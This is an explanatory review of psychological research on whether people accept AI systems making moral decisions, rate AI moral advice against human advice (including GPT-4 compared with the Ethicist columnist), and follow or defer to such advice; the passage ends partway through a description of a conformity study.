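# Public attitudes toward taking moral advice and moral decisions from AI

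## What did the 2018 studies find about machines making moral decisions?

Computer systems now take part in decisions that people have long treated as moral ones, such as who gets a donated kidney or whether a prisoner gets parole. Psychologists and behavioural economists study whether people find it acceptable for an artificial intelligence (AI) to settle a moral question, what people think of its advice, and whether they would let it choose for them. Much of this research goes back to *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), in which the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported nine studies of North American online workers. Bigman and Gray concluded that people do not want machines making such decisions, partly because people think machines lack a complete mind.

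An AI can play several roles in a moral decision, and people may feel differently about each. Suppose a child needs a risky operation. An AI decider has the final word on whether to operate. An AI advisor makes a recommendation, and a doctor then decides. An AI delegate makes the choice because a doctor who could have made it handed it over. Köbis, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *Bad machines corrupt good morals*, treat advisor and delegate as separate roles. They worry more about the delegate, because handing over a dubious task lets people profit from it and still feel good about themselves. The role also matters for attitudes, because someone judging an AI decider from the outside carries no responsibility for the outcome. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, argue from experiments with real donations that someone who faces the choice may be glad to pass it on.

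Bigman and Gray almost exclusively studied how people judge moral decision-making by machines from the outside. One of their nine studies included advice, and none gave participants a decision of their own to hand over to a machine.

### Algorithm aversion and mind perception

Algorithm aversion is a preference for a human over an algorithm or AI, even when the machine does the task as well or better. The reverse preference is called algorithm appreciation. The term "algorithm aversion" comes from research on forecasting. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people play a business school's admissions officer and predict how well applicants would do. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own predictions or a statistical model's. The model was more accurate, but people who had seen it make predictions, including mistaken ones, were less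 likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the human.

Bigman and Gray used a looser definition of aversion. They counted people as averse if they saw moral decisions by machines as less acceptable than those by adult humans, whether or not anyone knew how good the machine was.

Bigman and Gray base their explanation on mind perception, or how much mind people see in someone or something. Psychologists commonly measure it on two dimensions: agency, the perceived capacity to think, plan and act on intentions, and experience, the perceived capacity to feel, for example, pain, fear or compassion. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) describes the survey that made this scheme popular, in which people rated 13 entities, including a baby, a robot and God. They rated the robot's agency between that of a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old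 child, and its experience about the same as a dead person's. Bigman and Gray suspected that people want a moral decision-maker to have both capacities, and so would reject a machine that seems to have limited agency and almost no experience.

### Ratings of human and machine deciders

Most of the nine studies share a design. The researchers recruited around 240 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and paid them 20 or 30 cents. Half, chosen at random, read about a human making a life-and-death decision, and the other half read about a machine making it. Participants then rated their agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with three statements: that it is appropriate for this decider to make these decisions, that this decider should be the one to make them, and that this decider should be forbidden from making them. The researchers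 reversed the scores for the last statement and combined all three into a permissibility rating, which measures from 1 to 5 how acceptable it is for a given decider to make the decision.

In the simplest study, participants read that driving sometimes involves life-and-death decisions, and that in a new car model either a human driver or an autonomous computer program would make them. The human driver averaged 4.33 and the program 2.80.

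Researchers often compare gaps like this across studies using Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by their pooled standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual answers spread around the average). In the driving study, the standard deviations were 0.74 for the human and 1.13 for the program. With groups of about equal size, the pooled figure is √((0.74² + 1.13²) / 2), or 0.955. Dividing the difference in averages, 1.53, by 0.955 gives a d of 1.60. By convention, a d of 0.8 or more is large. Bigman and Gray had planned their sample sizes around an effect of 0.5.

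| Decision | Human | Machine | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, no outcome given | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.60 |
| Parole, no outcome given | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| Surgery, the child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| Drone strike, four children die | 2.97 | 1.69 | 1.17 |
| The same strike, compassion not mentioned | 2.77 | 1.65 | 1.03 |
| Drone strike, good and bad outcomes pooled | 3.53 | 1.90 | 1.50 |
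| Surgery, the child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 | 0.62 |

The values of d here are all calculated from the published means and standard deviations. Bigman and Gray report a d of 1.26 for the first drone study, which does not match the means and standard deviations they published.

The parole comparison was somewhat uneven. It compared a committee of legal and mental health experts and community representatives with "CompNet", a supercomputer that government agencies use for calculations, estimates and decision-making. Participants also read that parole depends partly on a convict's remorse and on emotional testimony from victims, which favoured the committee.

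People in the driving and parole studies may simply have expected the machine to choose badly, so in the next four studies the researchers held the decision and its result constant. In the surgery scenario, a boy called Jason will probably be permanently paralyzed after a car hits him. An operation could repair his spine but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Either Dr. Jones or "HealthComp", an autonomous statistics-based computer system, decides to operate, and Jason dies. In the military scenario, a drone finds a man who matches the description of a known terrorist in a crowded suburb of Baghdad. Either Colonel Jones or CompNet orders a missile strike. The missile misses the man and kills four children on their way to school.

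Participants rated the machine's decision as less permissible than the human's even when both did exactly the same thing with the same result. This was true after good outcomes too. When the strike killed the terrorist and caused only minor injuries to bystanders, permissibility ratings rose for both, and the gap between them did not change significantly. When Jason regained control of his body, Dr. Jones averaged 3.43 and the machine, HealthComp, averaged 2.71.

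The early surgery and drone texts told participants that the machine was "totally lacking in emotional compassion" and that the human had plenty, which could have created the attitude the researchers wanted to measure. They reran the drone study without those phrases and also left them out of the study with a successful surgery. The aversion still appeared both times, but it was smallest in the successful surgery study, at less than half the size of the driving effect.

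"Aversion" here means that participants were more uneasy about a machine making these choices than about a person making them. They were often uneasy about anyone making them. The self-driving program's rating of 2.80 was only a little below the neutral midpoint of 3, and after Jason's death even Dr. Jones's rating fell below the midpoint.

### Does perceived mind explain the gap?

In five of the studies, from the one on parole to the one on successful surgery, participants also rated the decision-maker's mind. In the parole study, they answered six questions about agency (such as thinking, planning and foresight) and six about experience (such as pain, fear, compassion and guilt), each on a scale from 1 to 5. The committee scored higher than CompNet on both agency (3.88 to 2.73) and experience (3.70 to 1.20).

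Bigman and Gray then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one factor's effect on another could be explained by a third. Roughly, the researchers measure how much less mind people see in the machine than in the human, then check whether, among people who read about the same decider, those who saw more mind in it also found it more acceptable. Multiplying the two results gives the part of the permissibility gap that perceived mind could explain. In the parole study, the gap was 1.62 points. Converted to the same scale, perceived agency could account for about 0.78 points and perceived experience for 0.18, leaving about 0.64 unexplained.

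In the other four studies, perceived mind also accounted for much of the gap. Once the researchers controlled for it, no significant difference between human and machine remained in the failed surgery, the successful surgery, the first drone study or the drone rerun. But the relative contributions of agency and experience varied considerably. Agency accounted for most of the effect in the parole study, while experience accounted for about four times as much as agency in the first drone study. In the successful surgery, only the agency path was statistically significant. The studies therefore offer decent support for the role of perceived mind as a whole, but rather little for claims about which dimension matters more.

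Mediation is also weaker evidence than an experiment that changes perceived mind and measures the effect on permissibility. Bigman and Gray could randomly assign people to read about a human or a machine, but not to see more or less mind in it. Someone who dislikes the idea of a computer ordering missile strikes may rate its capacity to think lower for that reason, in which case the moral judgment produces the mind rating. Or a general distrust of computers could lower both. In the drone study with two outcomes, participants credited the decider with more mind when the strike succeeded (2.89 on average) than when it failed (2.56), although the description of the decider was the same, which suggests that mind ratings shift with how people feel about the story.

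In a better test near the end of the paper, 485 people read about a human, Colonel Jones, deciding on a risky missile strike, and the researchers varied how much agency and experience the text gave him. His permissibility rating was 3.27 with high agency and 2.71 with low agency, and 3.24 with high experience and 2.76 with low experience. With random assignment, this is good evidence that how a decider's mind is described affects whether people accept the decision as his to make. But the result may not apply to machines, because readers may see an officer who cannot feel as disturbed but would not expect a computer to feel.

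### Attempts to reduce the aversion

Study 8 came closest to running that test on a machine. All 240 participants learned that HealthComp would make the surgery decision, then heard a recording of it speaking, either in an expressionless computer voice that described itself as devoid of emotion or in an expressive voice that described itself as able to feel. The expressive version raised perceived experience from 1.14 to 1.95, but the rise in permissibility, from 2.29 to 2.43, was not statistically significant.

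Bigman and Gray suspect that two effects cancelled out. Seeing more mind in the machine may have made it more acceptable, but a computer that professes feelings may also have unnerved people, a reaction known as the uncanny valley. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that the manipulation was weak. People still saw very little feeling in HealthComp, which scored 1.95, compared with about 4 for Dr. Jones in the earlier surgery studies. Study 8 therefore neither confirms the mind explanation nor weakens it much. Researchers can change how much mind people see in a machine by other means. *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust* reports that written descriptions of a bot's capacities changed how people treated it in economic games, although the bot made no moral decisions in those games.

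People were more willing to accept the machine when it only gave advice. In Study 7, 100 people chose who should make the decision about Jason's surgery. Four chose HealthComp, 32 chose Dr. Jones alone, and 64 chose Dr. Jones after a recommendation from HealthComp. So 96 wanted a human to make the final decision, but 68 wanted the machine involved. Bigman and Gray emphasize the 32 who rejected the machine even as an advisor, as a sign of how stubborn the aversion is, but one could equally emphasize the 64 who wanted its advice. The study is small, and Bigman and Gray urge caution in interpreting it, but it was an early sign that people might welcome moral advice from a machine they would not allow to decide. Later researchers tested this possibility by having people rate such advice directly.

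Study 9 was about skill, and its two halves had very different results. In the first, 201 people chose between Dr. Jones and a machine, HealthComp, for the surgery decision. When both had a success rate of 75%, 7% chose HealthComp, compared with 72% when its success rate was 95% and the doctor's was 75%. The remaining 28% chose the doctor despite knowing that the doctor's success rate was lower, which is algorithm aversion in the strict sense.

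In the second half, each participant rated either the doctor, Dr. Jones, or the machine, HealthComp, with a success rate of either 75% or 95%. Everyone read that doctors average 75%, so they could compare the decider with a typical doctor. HealthComp's average rating was 2.49 and Dr. Jones's was 2.94, and the higher success rate did not significantly improve the ratings of either.

A 95% success rate did not make even a human surgeon more acceptable, so the permissibility rating probably captures something other than expected performance, perhaps who has the standing to decide. People think about results when they choose between two deciders, but when they rate one on its own, they seem to think about whether it should be the one deciding. Both methods are valid, but they can give opposite impressions of the same public, and most of the 2018 evidence comes from ratings of a single decider.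 The gap in this half of Study 9 was also the smallest in the paper (d of about 0.38).

### How far the results reach

Bigman and Gray acknowledge the limits of their studies. They chose life-and-death dilemmas as the clearest cases of moral decisions, but few moral questions in ordinary life are like that. All their participants were online workers from the United States and Canada, and Bigman and Gray note that answers might differ where people are more familiar with robots, such as in Japan. Participants also judged strangers' cases from a distance, and Bigman and Gray leave open whether people would feel the same about a decision affecting their own child.

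The most important gap in the nine studies is that they included no comparison with non-moral decisions, so their results cannot show that the aversion is specific to moral decisions. People might have rated the machine just as poorly for choosing a company's suppliers. Dietvorst and colleagues had already found aversion in a forecasting task with no moral dilemma. Later reviews, which Hüholt and Szech summarise, describe algorithm aversion as especially pronounced for decisions with moral aspects, but that conclusion needs evidence from outside the nine studies.

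In another 2018 paper, *When Do People Want AI to Make Decisions?*, Kramer, Schaich Borg and colleagues gave people 18 scenarios and asked whether humans or computers should make each decision. The scenarios ranged from criminal sentencing to picking advertisements and setting a vehicle's following distance. Participants leaned towards computers for advertisements and following distances, probably having heard of computers already doing those jobs. People who believed computers are good at complicated tasks were more likely to prefer them, as were people familiar with computers making that kind of decision. Each association appeared in every survey that measured it, which was either two or all three surveys. Age made no difference, and no personality scale gave a consistent result. Whether a human could override the computer also made no difference, which is surprising given the popularity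 of the advised doctor in Study 7.

Kramer and colleagues also changed people's opinions with a short article about kidney exchanges, which match patients with other patients' willing donors. Readers shifted about half a point towards letting computers run the exchanges. The shift was largest among people who read both that some exchanges already use computers and that computers are thought to achieve higher success rates. Their views seem less like a fixed moral conviction than one might expect from the ratings of CompNet.

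The 2018 evidence on delegation agreed with Bigman and Gray's findings. Gogoll and Uhl (2018), in *Rage against the machine*, used economic games and found that people preferred to delegate tasks affecting third parties to a human rather than a machine. Observers also gave smaller rewards to those who chose a machine. Hüholt and Szech later found that people preferred to delegate to a machine when a real donation was at stake.

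The moral decisions in these studies also always required judgment in a hard case. But much moral work consists of applying rules that somebody else has settled, such as checking suppliers for forced labour. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies in which consumers rated AI more favourably than humans for this work, because they did not suspect it of ulterior motives.

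CompNet and HealthComp were imaginary statistics-based computers, and participants read about them years before the public could get a considered answer to a moral question from a chatbot. Participants had only a name and a line or two of description to go on, plus a picture of a supercomputer in the parole study. Chatbots have not led people to see much feeling in machines, however. When Ladak and colleagues had 975 Americans rate 26 entities, ChatGPT's rating for capacity to feel pleasure and pain did not differ significantly from a rock's. If people resist machines making moral decisions mainly because they think machines lack feeling, chatbots should meet about as much resistance on moral questions as HealthComp did.

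## Do people think AI moral advice is worse than human advice?

People tend to rate AI moral advice at least as highly as human advice when they do not know that an AI wrote it. When they do know, they tend to rate it somewhat lower, and most would rather ask a human in the first place. A study's results therefore depend partly on whether it collected blind ratings, from people who were not told who wrote the advice, or labelled ratings, from people who were told, truly or falsely, that a human or an AI wrote it.

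The AI in these studies was a large language model, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models write out their reasons, so participants could judge actual advice, which CompNet and HealthComp did not provide.

### Blind ratings

One early comparison used The Ethicist, a New York Times column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' dilemmas. Terwiesch and Meincke (2023), in *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 20 of these dilemmas and one of Appiah's replies as a sample of his style. The Times had published all 20 after the model's release, so GPT-4 could not have learned Appiah's answers in training. Online workers, business students and a small panel of clergy and academics rated the two sets of advice equally useful on average. In the full results, published in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*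 (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026), raters who had to choose between the two replies picked GPT-4's 57% of the time. The preference was statistically significant only among the online workers, who picked GPT-4's reply 59.6% of the time.

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 why ten acts, ranging from robbing someone at gunpoint to wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, were or were not wrong. They then had 286 Americans compare its answers with the best ones from 68 students on an introductory philosophy course. The raters found GPT-4's answers more intelligent, rational, fair, trustworthy and virtuous, and agreed with them more. Ratings of compassion, emotion and bias did not differ significantly. Only seven people guessed that a machine had written any of the answers. But when told that one answer in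 each pair came from a computer, participants identified it correctly about 71% of the time.

Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared AI with both ordinary people and the ethicist Appiah. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, raters in the first study found a GPT model's moral explanations more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than those of human participants. They also agreed with the model more often, though the differences were small.

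In the second study, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, written either by Appiah or by GPT-4o, then OpenAI's latest model. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, but the two did not differ significantly in nuance. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, describes GPT-4o's overall lead as slight. Meincke and colleagues point out that GPT-4o's training data overlapped in time with some of the columns, so it could have seen Appiah's answers. But GPT-4 had not seen his answers to the 20 dilemmas it was given, and it still matched him.

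Kurt Gray co-wrote both this paper and the 2018 one on aversion to machines making moral decisions. The two results are compatible because participants in 2018 said whether something they knew to be a machine should have the final word, while those in 2025 rated the quality of a piece of writing without knowing who or what had written it.

People could also have given these blind ratings without seeing more mind in machines than they did in 2018, since they presumably imagined a human author. More than half of Aharoni and colleagues' participants thought that undergraduates had written everything they read. The recent paper *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* summarises earlier research as showing that people generally credit chatbots with moderate agency and minimal experience.

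### When people know or suspect the source

Meincke and colleagues tested whether knowing the source of moral advice affects how people judge it. They split 642 online participants into three groups and showed them dilemmas from the same set of 20. The first group saw only the dilemmas and said whether they would prefer advice from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the AI 27.4% of the time. The second group read Appiah's and GPT-4's replies with truthful labels and chose GPT-4's as more useful 46.8% of the time. The third group read the same replies without labels and chose GPT-4's 53.7% of the time.

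The label therefore lowered GPT-4's share by about seven percentage points. The gap between the first two groups is much larger, at 19 points. People may warm to AI advice once they have read some, but the two groups also answered different questions. The first group said whom they wanted to hear from, and the second said which text was more useful. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that the different wording may explain some of the rise. Someone could find the machine's reply more useful and still want to talk to a person. Aharoni and colleagues' participants seem to have felt this way. They had preferred GPT-4's answers, but when asked how willing they were to consider asking a chatbot for moral advice, they averaged only 2.38 on a scale from 1 to 5.

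For four of the 20 dilemmas, people chose the AI less often after reading its advice. These dilemmas were less emotional, such as whether to move someone's unattended beach gear, and Appiah had given clear instructions while GPT-4 was more abstract.

Anti-AI bias also appears when people have to guess who wrote an answer. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri reported it in *The Moral Turing Test* (2024) and described it more fully in *A moral Turing test* (2026). Their 230 participants read answers to 60 scenarios, some written by humans and some by OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 models. For each answer, they guessed the source and said whether they agreed with the verdict and the reasoning. They agreed less with answers they believed came from an AI, regardless of who had written them. But in the most emotionally difficult dilemmas, such as whether to push one person off a bridge to save five, they agreed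 more with the answers that did come from an AI, which they tended to attribute to humans.

The bias was largest (Cohen's d = 0.67) in scenarios with no moral stakes, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. It was smaller in the two kinds of moral dilemma (d = 0.31 and 0.50).

This may not be prejudice, though. Participants formed their own beliefs about the source, so they may sometimes have suspected an AI because they disliked an argument, for example because they found it cold. The word patterns make this plausible. Words about costs and benefits, such as "save" and "lives", were associated with disagreement. When Garcia and colleagues had a model rewrite some of the AI answers to look more human, similar words also led participants to suspect an AI.

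### Identical advice, different labels

Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, avoided this problem by assigning the labels at random. They ran four studies with 2,604 participants in the United Kingdom and registered their hypotheses and main analyses in advance. In the two largest studies, each participant read advice from either human experts or artificial moral advisors (AI systems that give advice on ethical decisions).

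Participants first gave their own view of a dilemma. In one dilemma, people are hiding from enemy soldiers in a cellar, and someone must decide whether to smother a crying baby to keep the soldiers from finding everyone. Participants then read the advisor's recommendation and a one-sentence justification, which was worded identically whether the advisor was a human or an AI.

Participants in both studies trusted the AI less, were less willing to trust it on other issues, and said they would blame someone more for following its advice. But their trust depended much more on whether they agreed with the advice than on whether it was labeled as coming from AI.

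Participants who agreed with a human advisor took this as a sign that they would agree again on a different moral problem. Those who agreed with an AI were less inclined to think so, and expected to disagree with it in future more than they would with a human. Myers and Everett suggest that people suspect good advice from an AI is a fluke. If so, one good answer from an AI increases people's trust in its next answer less than one from a person would. This could partly explain why people who find AI advice useful still say they would rather ask a human.

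### Distrust of utilitarian advisors

Myers and Everett also varied the content of the advice. Half the recommendations were utilitarian, meaning they advised choosing whatever brings the best total outcome, even if someone is harmed to get it. For example, one recommendation was to smother the baby for the greater good. The other half appealed to a duty, such as the duty not to kill.

Participants trusted utilitarian advisors less in cases like the baby's, where the death is the means of saving the others. They trusted them more when the death was a side effect, as when someone diverts poisonous gas from a room with several people into a room with one. Much of this reflects participants' own opinions, since 70% favoured the sacrifice in the side-effect cases and only 42% in the others. But when Myers and Everett controlled for agreement with the advisor, participants trusted utilitarian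 advisors less in both kinds of case.

The next study added dilemmas in which nobody dies. In one, a woman can spend a week building houses for charity or keep her lonely, housebound mother company. Participants trusted utilitarian advisors less in these dilemmas too, but the effect disappeared once the analysis accounted for whether participants agreed with the advisor. In the dilemmas about killing one person to save several, the effect remained. It was smaller for AI advisors than for human ones, although participants trusted AI advisors less to begin with.

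Expectations probably explain the difference. Judging by how surprised they said they were, participants expected more utilitarian advice from an AI and more non-utilitarian advice from a human. Myers and Everett tested this again with 377 people, without labelling the advisors. In the scenario, a gunman tells a man called James that if he kills one colleague at random, a bomb will not go off and five others will live. Participants saw how four advisors responded to this case and two variations.

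| Advisor | Kill one to save five? | Same case, but James is a woman | Kill one to save about 1,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always utilitarian | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Never utilitarian | No | No | No |
| Responds to the numbers | No | No | Yes |
| Responds to an irrelevant detail | No | Yes | No |

Participants most trusted the advisor that never gave utilitarian advice, even over the one that changed its answer for a good reason, and least trusted the one swayed by an irrelevant detail. When told that at least one of the four was an AI and asked which was most likely to be, 48.5% picked the advisor that always favoured the sacrifice, roughly double what random guessing would give. Many people seem to expect an AI to make moral decisions by rigidly counting lives. That expectation may not be very firm, because in a smaller study without an always-utilitarian advisor, participants thought the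 erratic one was most likely to be the AI.

Real models have not always fitted the stereotype that AI is utilitarian. Garcia and colleagues found that their GPT-3.5 models were no more utilitarian than humans, and one was less utilitarian in the most emotional dilemmas. But *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next.

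### From good ratings to moral expertise

Treating someone as a moral expert means relying on them in future cases, including when one cannot judge the answer oneself. Dillion and colleagues describe their ratings as a measure of perceived moral expertise, but rating a text one has just read does not measure this reliance. Myers and Everett's question about future agreement comes closer, and on that question AI advisors did worse than humans.

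It is also unclear how much the ratings reflect the moral content of the advice rather than its style. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a 2025 reply to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes GPT-4's apparent superiority to style. In Aharoni and colleagues' study, GPT-4's answers were about a quarter longer than the students', even after the researchers capped their length. Afterward, 70% of participants named length as a difference between the two, and as many named word choice. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, Terwiesch himself said that the appeal of a model's moral advice is hard to separate from its delivery.

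A chatbot's tone can affect how people judge it, even when they know it is a chatbot. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*, participants generally trusted a warm chatbot more when little was at stake. In severe cases, they credited a competent-sounding chatbot with more moral agency and emotional capacity.

Style is probably not the whole explanation. GPT-4 had a sample of Appiah's prose to imitate, which should have narrowed any difference in style, and raters still liked its advice at least as much as his. Garcia and colleagues found that length and typing errors affected guesses about the source but had no significant effect on agreement. They also had a model rewrite AI answers in plain language with a few spelling mistakes, and the preference for AI answers in the most emotional dilemmas disappeared.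 The change in style may not be the reason, though, because the model also had to cut each answer to under 120 characters, which must have removed a good deal of reasoning.

The choice of raters and of human advisers to compare with AI raises further doubts. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, told Scientific American that online workers who read quickly may reject an answer that Appiah had thought about long and carefully. Terwiesch and Meincke's expert panel, which was meant to address this kind of objection, chose GPT-4's advice 55.5% of the time. But the panel had only 11 members, too few to settle the matter.

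Appiah is also only one columnist, but Meincke and colleagues cite an earlier study in which raters preferred ChatGPT's advice to that of several professional sources. A columnist is still a stranger writing for a newspaper's readers, and none of these studies compared a model with a friend, relative or priest who knows the person asking. That comparison would be the most relevant to ordinary life.

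People may also take intelligence as a sign of good character. Myers and Everett's *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026) examines the unspoken assumption that a more intelligent AI will be more moral, and contrasts it with the orthogonality thesis, a philosophical argument that a machine can become more intelligent without becoming more moral. The blind raters in Aharoni and colleagues' study distinguished somewhat between intelligence and character. Across the ten pairs, the typical participant favoured GPT-4 by a net three answers on intelligence, but by only one on virtue and one on trustworthiness.

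All the models in these comparisons are now old. Meincke and colleagues' 2026 paper still uses GPT-4, and Garcia and colleagues' paper uses GPT-3.5. Better models may well get higher blind ratings, but that would not necessarily help them once people know the source. Garcia and colleagues think the bias against answers believed to come from an AI is the finding most likely to carry over to newer models, because they attribute it to people favouring their own group rather than to anything about GPT-3.5. They add that this still needs testing.

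## Do people follow AI moral advice or let AI decide for them?

AI advice shifts people's moral judgments about as much as human advice does, even though people rate AI advisors as less trustworthy. When people face a moral choice, most decide for themselves, but more will hand the decision to an AI than to another member of the public. These findings come from experiments that recorded how people responded to advice or whether they delegated a decision, which can differ from how they rate AI.

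### Advice on the trolley problem

For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT several times, in different words, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They did this two weeks after its release in late 2022, and it sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it.

Participants in the United States each read one of these answers and then judged a version of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch version, someone can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In the bridge version, someone can stop it by pushing a large stranger off a bridge. Some read that the answer came from ChatGPT, and others that it came from a moral advisor.

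The advice influenced judgments in both versions, whichever source people read about. Most people normally oppose pushing the stranger, but most of those who read advice to push him said that doing so was right. Participants also seemed unaware of the influence. Eighty percent said they would have made the same judgment without advice, but the judgments they said they would have made still varied with the advice they had read.

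The analysis covered only 767 of the 1,851 people recruited, because it left out anyone who could not afterwards identify both the advisor and the advice. People who had not taken in the advice presumably did not follow it, so the average effect across everyone who saw it was probably smaller than the analysis found.

Krügel and colleagues ran a follow-up in May 2023 to test whether the chatbot's arguments were what persuaded people. They circulated it as *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) and published it as *Justification optional* (2026). In the follow-up, 1,269 people judged the bridge version after reading a recommendation with or without an argument. The table shows how many people in each experiment thought it right to push the stranger.

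| Experiment | Named source | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, with argument | Moral advisor | 72% | 17% |
| First, with argument | ChatGPT | 63% | 25% |
| Follow-up, with argument | Moral advisor | 75% | 18% |
| Follow-up, with argument | ChatGPT | 70% | 27% |
| Follow-up, no argument | Moral advisor | 78% | 19% |
| Follow-up, no argument | ChatGPT | 77% | 23% |

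Arguments made no significant difference for either source. The sources did not differ significantly in either experiment, although the gap between the last two columns is somewhat smaller for ChatGPT in all three comparisons. In the first experiment, the gap was 38 points for ChatGPT and 55 for the moral advisor, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). The AI label may therefore slightly reduce the influence of advice.

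Krügel and colleagues suggest that people follow any advice that offers a way out of an unpleasant dilemma, then find a justification afterwards. Their evidence is that people who followed ChatGPT's advice rated it as more plausible than people who followed identical advice from the moral advisor, even though they credited ChatGPT with less moral authority. But this comparison includes only people who followed the advice, and someone who thinks little of a source may follow it because the advice already seemed plausible.

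### The laptop promised to an uncle

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tested advice on everyday choices between one's own interests and someone else's. In one dilemma, a person has agreed to sell their uncle an old laptop for $200, then learns that it would sell for $300 online.

In Study 1, 189 people in the UK read six such dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice. Some participants always read selfish advice, for example that the extra $100 could pay for future upgrades and that the uncle would understand. Others always read altruistic advice, for example that keeping a promise builds trust. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but some participants read that it came from a philosopher called Frederick Shields. Participants then marked what should be done on a scale from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the altruistic one).

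Selfish advice made answers about 13 points more selfish than altruistic advice did, and it made no significant difference whether the advice was labeled as coming from a philosopher or ChatGPT. Yet participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT, and as more trustworthy when the advice was altruistic. Myers and Everett also found lower trust in AI, but here it did not noticeably reduce the AI's influence. Wolff likewise reports in a dissertation that AI and human advisors did not differ meaningfully in persuasiveness across four studies.

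Study 2 tested whether an AI's own record matters. 490 people first gave their view on either the laptop dilemma or one about selling a used car. They then asked "AdviceAI" two questions of their own. AdviceAI was really GPT-4o, instructed to give either useful or useless answers. In the useless version, one participant who asked about teammates not doing their share was told the solution was daily interpretive dance and three varieties of potted plants. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated the quality of the useful version at 38.0 and the useless one at −33.4.

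AdviceAI then appeared to give advice on the original dilemma, but the text was actually the sensible advice from Study 1. Participants changed their answers in the direction of the advice, and the AI's earlier performance had no significant effect on how far they moved. The published estimates imply that selfish advice moved people about 18 points whether the AI's earlier answers had been useful or absurd. Altruistic advice moved them about 6 points after useful answers and 11 after absurd ones, so absurd answers were, if anything, associated with slightly more influence. The margin of error allows for only a modest loss of influence.

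However, the 18-point shift is probably larger than usual, because Landes and colleagues chose the two dilemmas in which AI advice had the clearest effects in Study 1.

The 663 people in Study 3 had a similar conversation with the useful version of AdviceAI, then read selfish advice on their dilemma in one of three forms. One group read the recommendation with good reasons. Another read the recommendation without reasons, plus a neutral restatement of the situation to make the text equally long. The third read the recommendation with absurd reasons, for example that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated at a price of $200.

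The recommendation alone made people's judgments about 7 points more selfish, and adding good reasons did not shift them significantly further. Absurd reasons instead made judgments about 7 points more altruistic. Landes and colleagues had not predicted this reversal and advise caution about it.

### Is this moral deference?

Landes and colleagues conclude that their participants showed moral deference, meaning that they adopted a moral judgment because an advisor gave it rather than because they had weighed the reasons. They argue that if the reasons had persuaded participants, advice given without reasons should have had less influence. They think people check each piece of advice for obvious faults and follow it if it seems good enough.

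Deferring to others is often sensible. Someone who believes a physicist about the states of matter does not need to repeat the experiments. But many philosophers think morality is different, and that it is odd to believe eating meat is wrong solely because a priest or an ethics professor says so. Landes and colleagues worry that people who take their moral views from a chatbot will come to depend on it and will not develop their own moral understanding. They think deferring to language models is especially inappropriate because, in their view, these models produce likely text regardless of whether it is true.

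The evidence that people deferred to the advice is weaker than the evidence that it affected their judgments. The averages in Study 3 imply that advice with good reasons shifted judgments by about 10 points, compared with 7 for the bare recommendation. This difference was not significant, but that does not prove that reasons add nothing. Landes and colleagues planned the sample to detect a difference of 0.25 standard deviations in final judgments, or nearly 9 points, so the study could easily have missed a real advantage of 3 points.

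Study 3 also had no group that answered twice without reading advice. People's first answers averaged about 25 on the altruistic side, and some may have drifted towards the middle just because they had to answer again. Drift cannot explain the results of Study 2, where altruistic and selfish advice moved people in opposite directions. But it could explain some of the 7-point shift after the bare recommendation, and the argument that people defer to the AI depends on that shift.

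A more basic problem is that participants given only a bare recommendation could have supplied the missing reason themselves and found it convincing, which would not be deference. The reason for selling a laptop to the higher bidder is obvious, and the recommendation came with a reminder that the internet price was $300. In the trolley problem, everyone also knows that pushing the stranger saves five people. A proper test of deference would need advice whose reasons people could not easily guess.

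In another experiment, reasons did make a difference. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) adapted a classic conformity test, in which a person answers after hearing a group agree on an answer that seems wrong. The 165 participants included a control group that answered alone. The others answered 18 moral dilemmas after hearing from four actors posing as fellow participants, an AI that gave only its answers, or an AI that added a sentence or two of ethical reasoning. The "AI" was a set of recordings in a robotic voice. On 12 of the dilemmas, the actors or the AI gave answers that went against common moral opinion.

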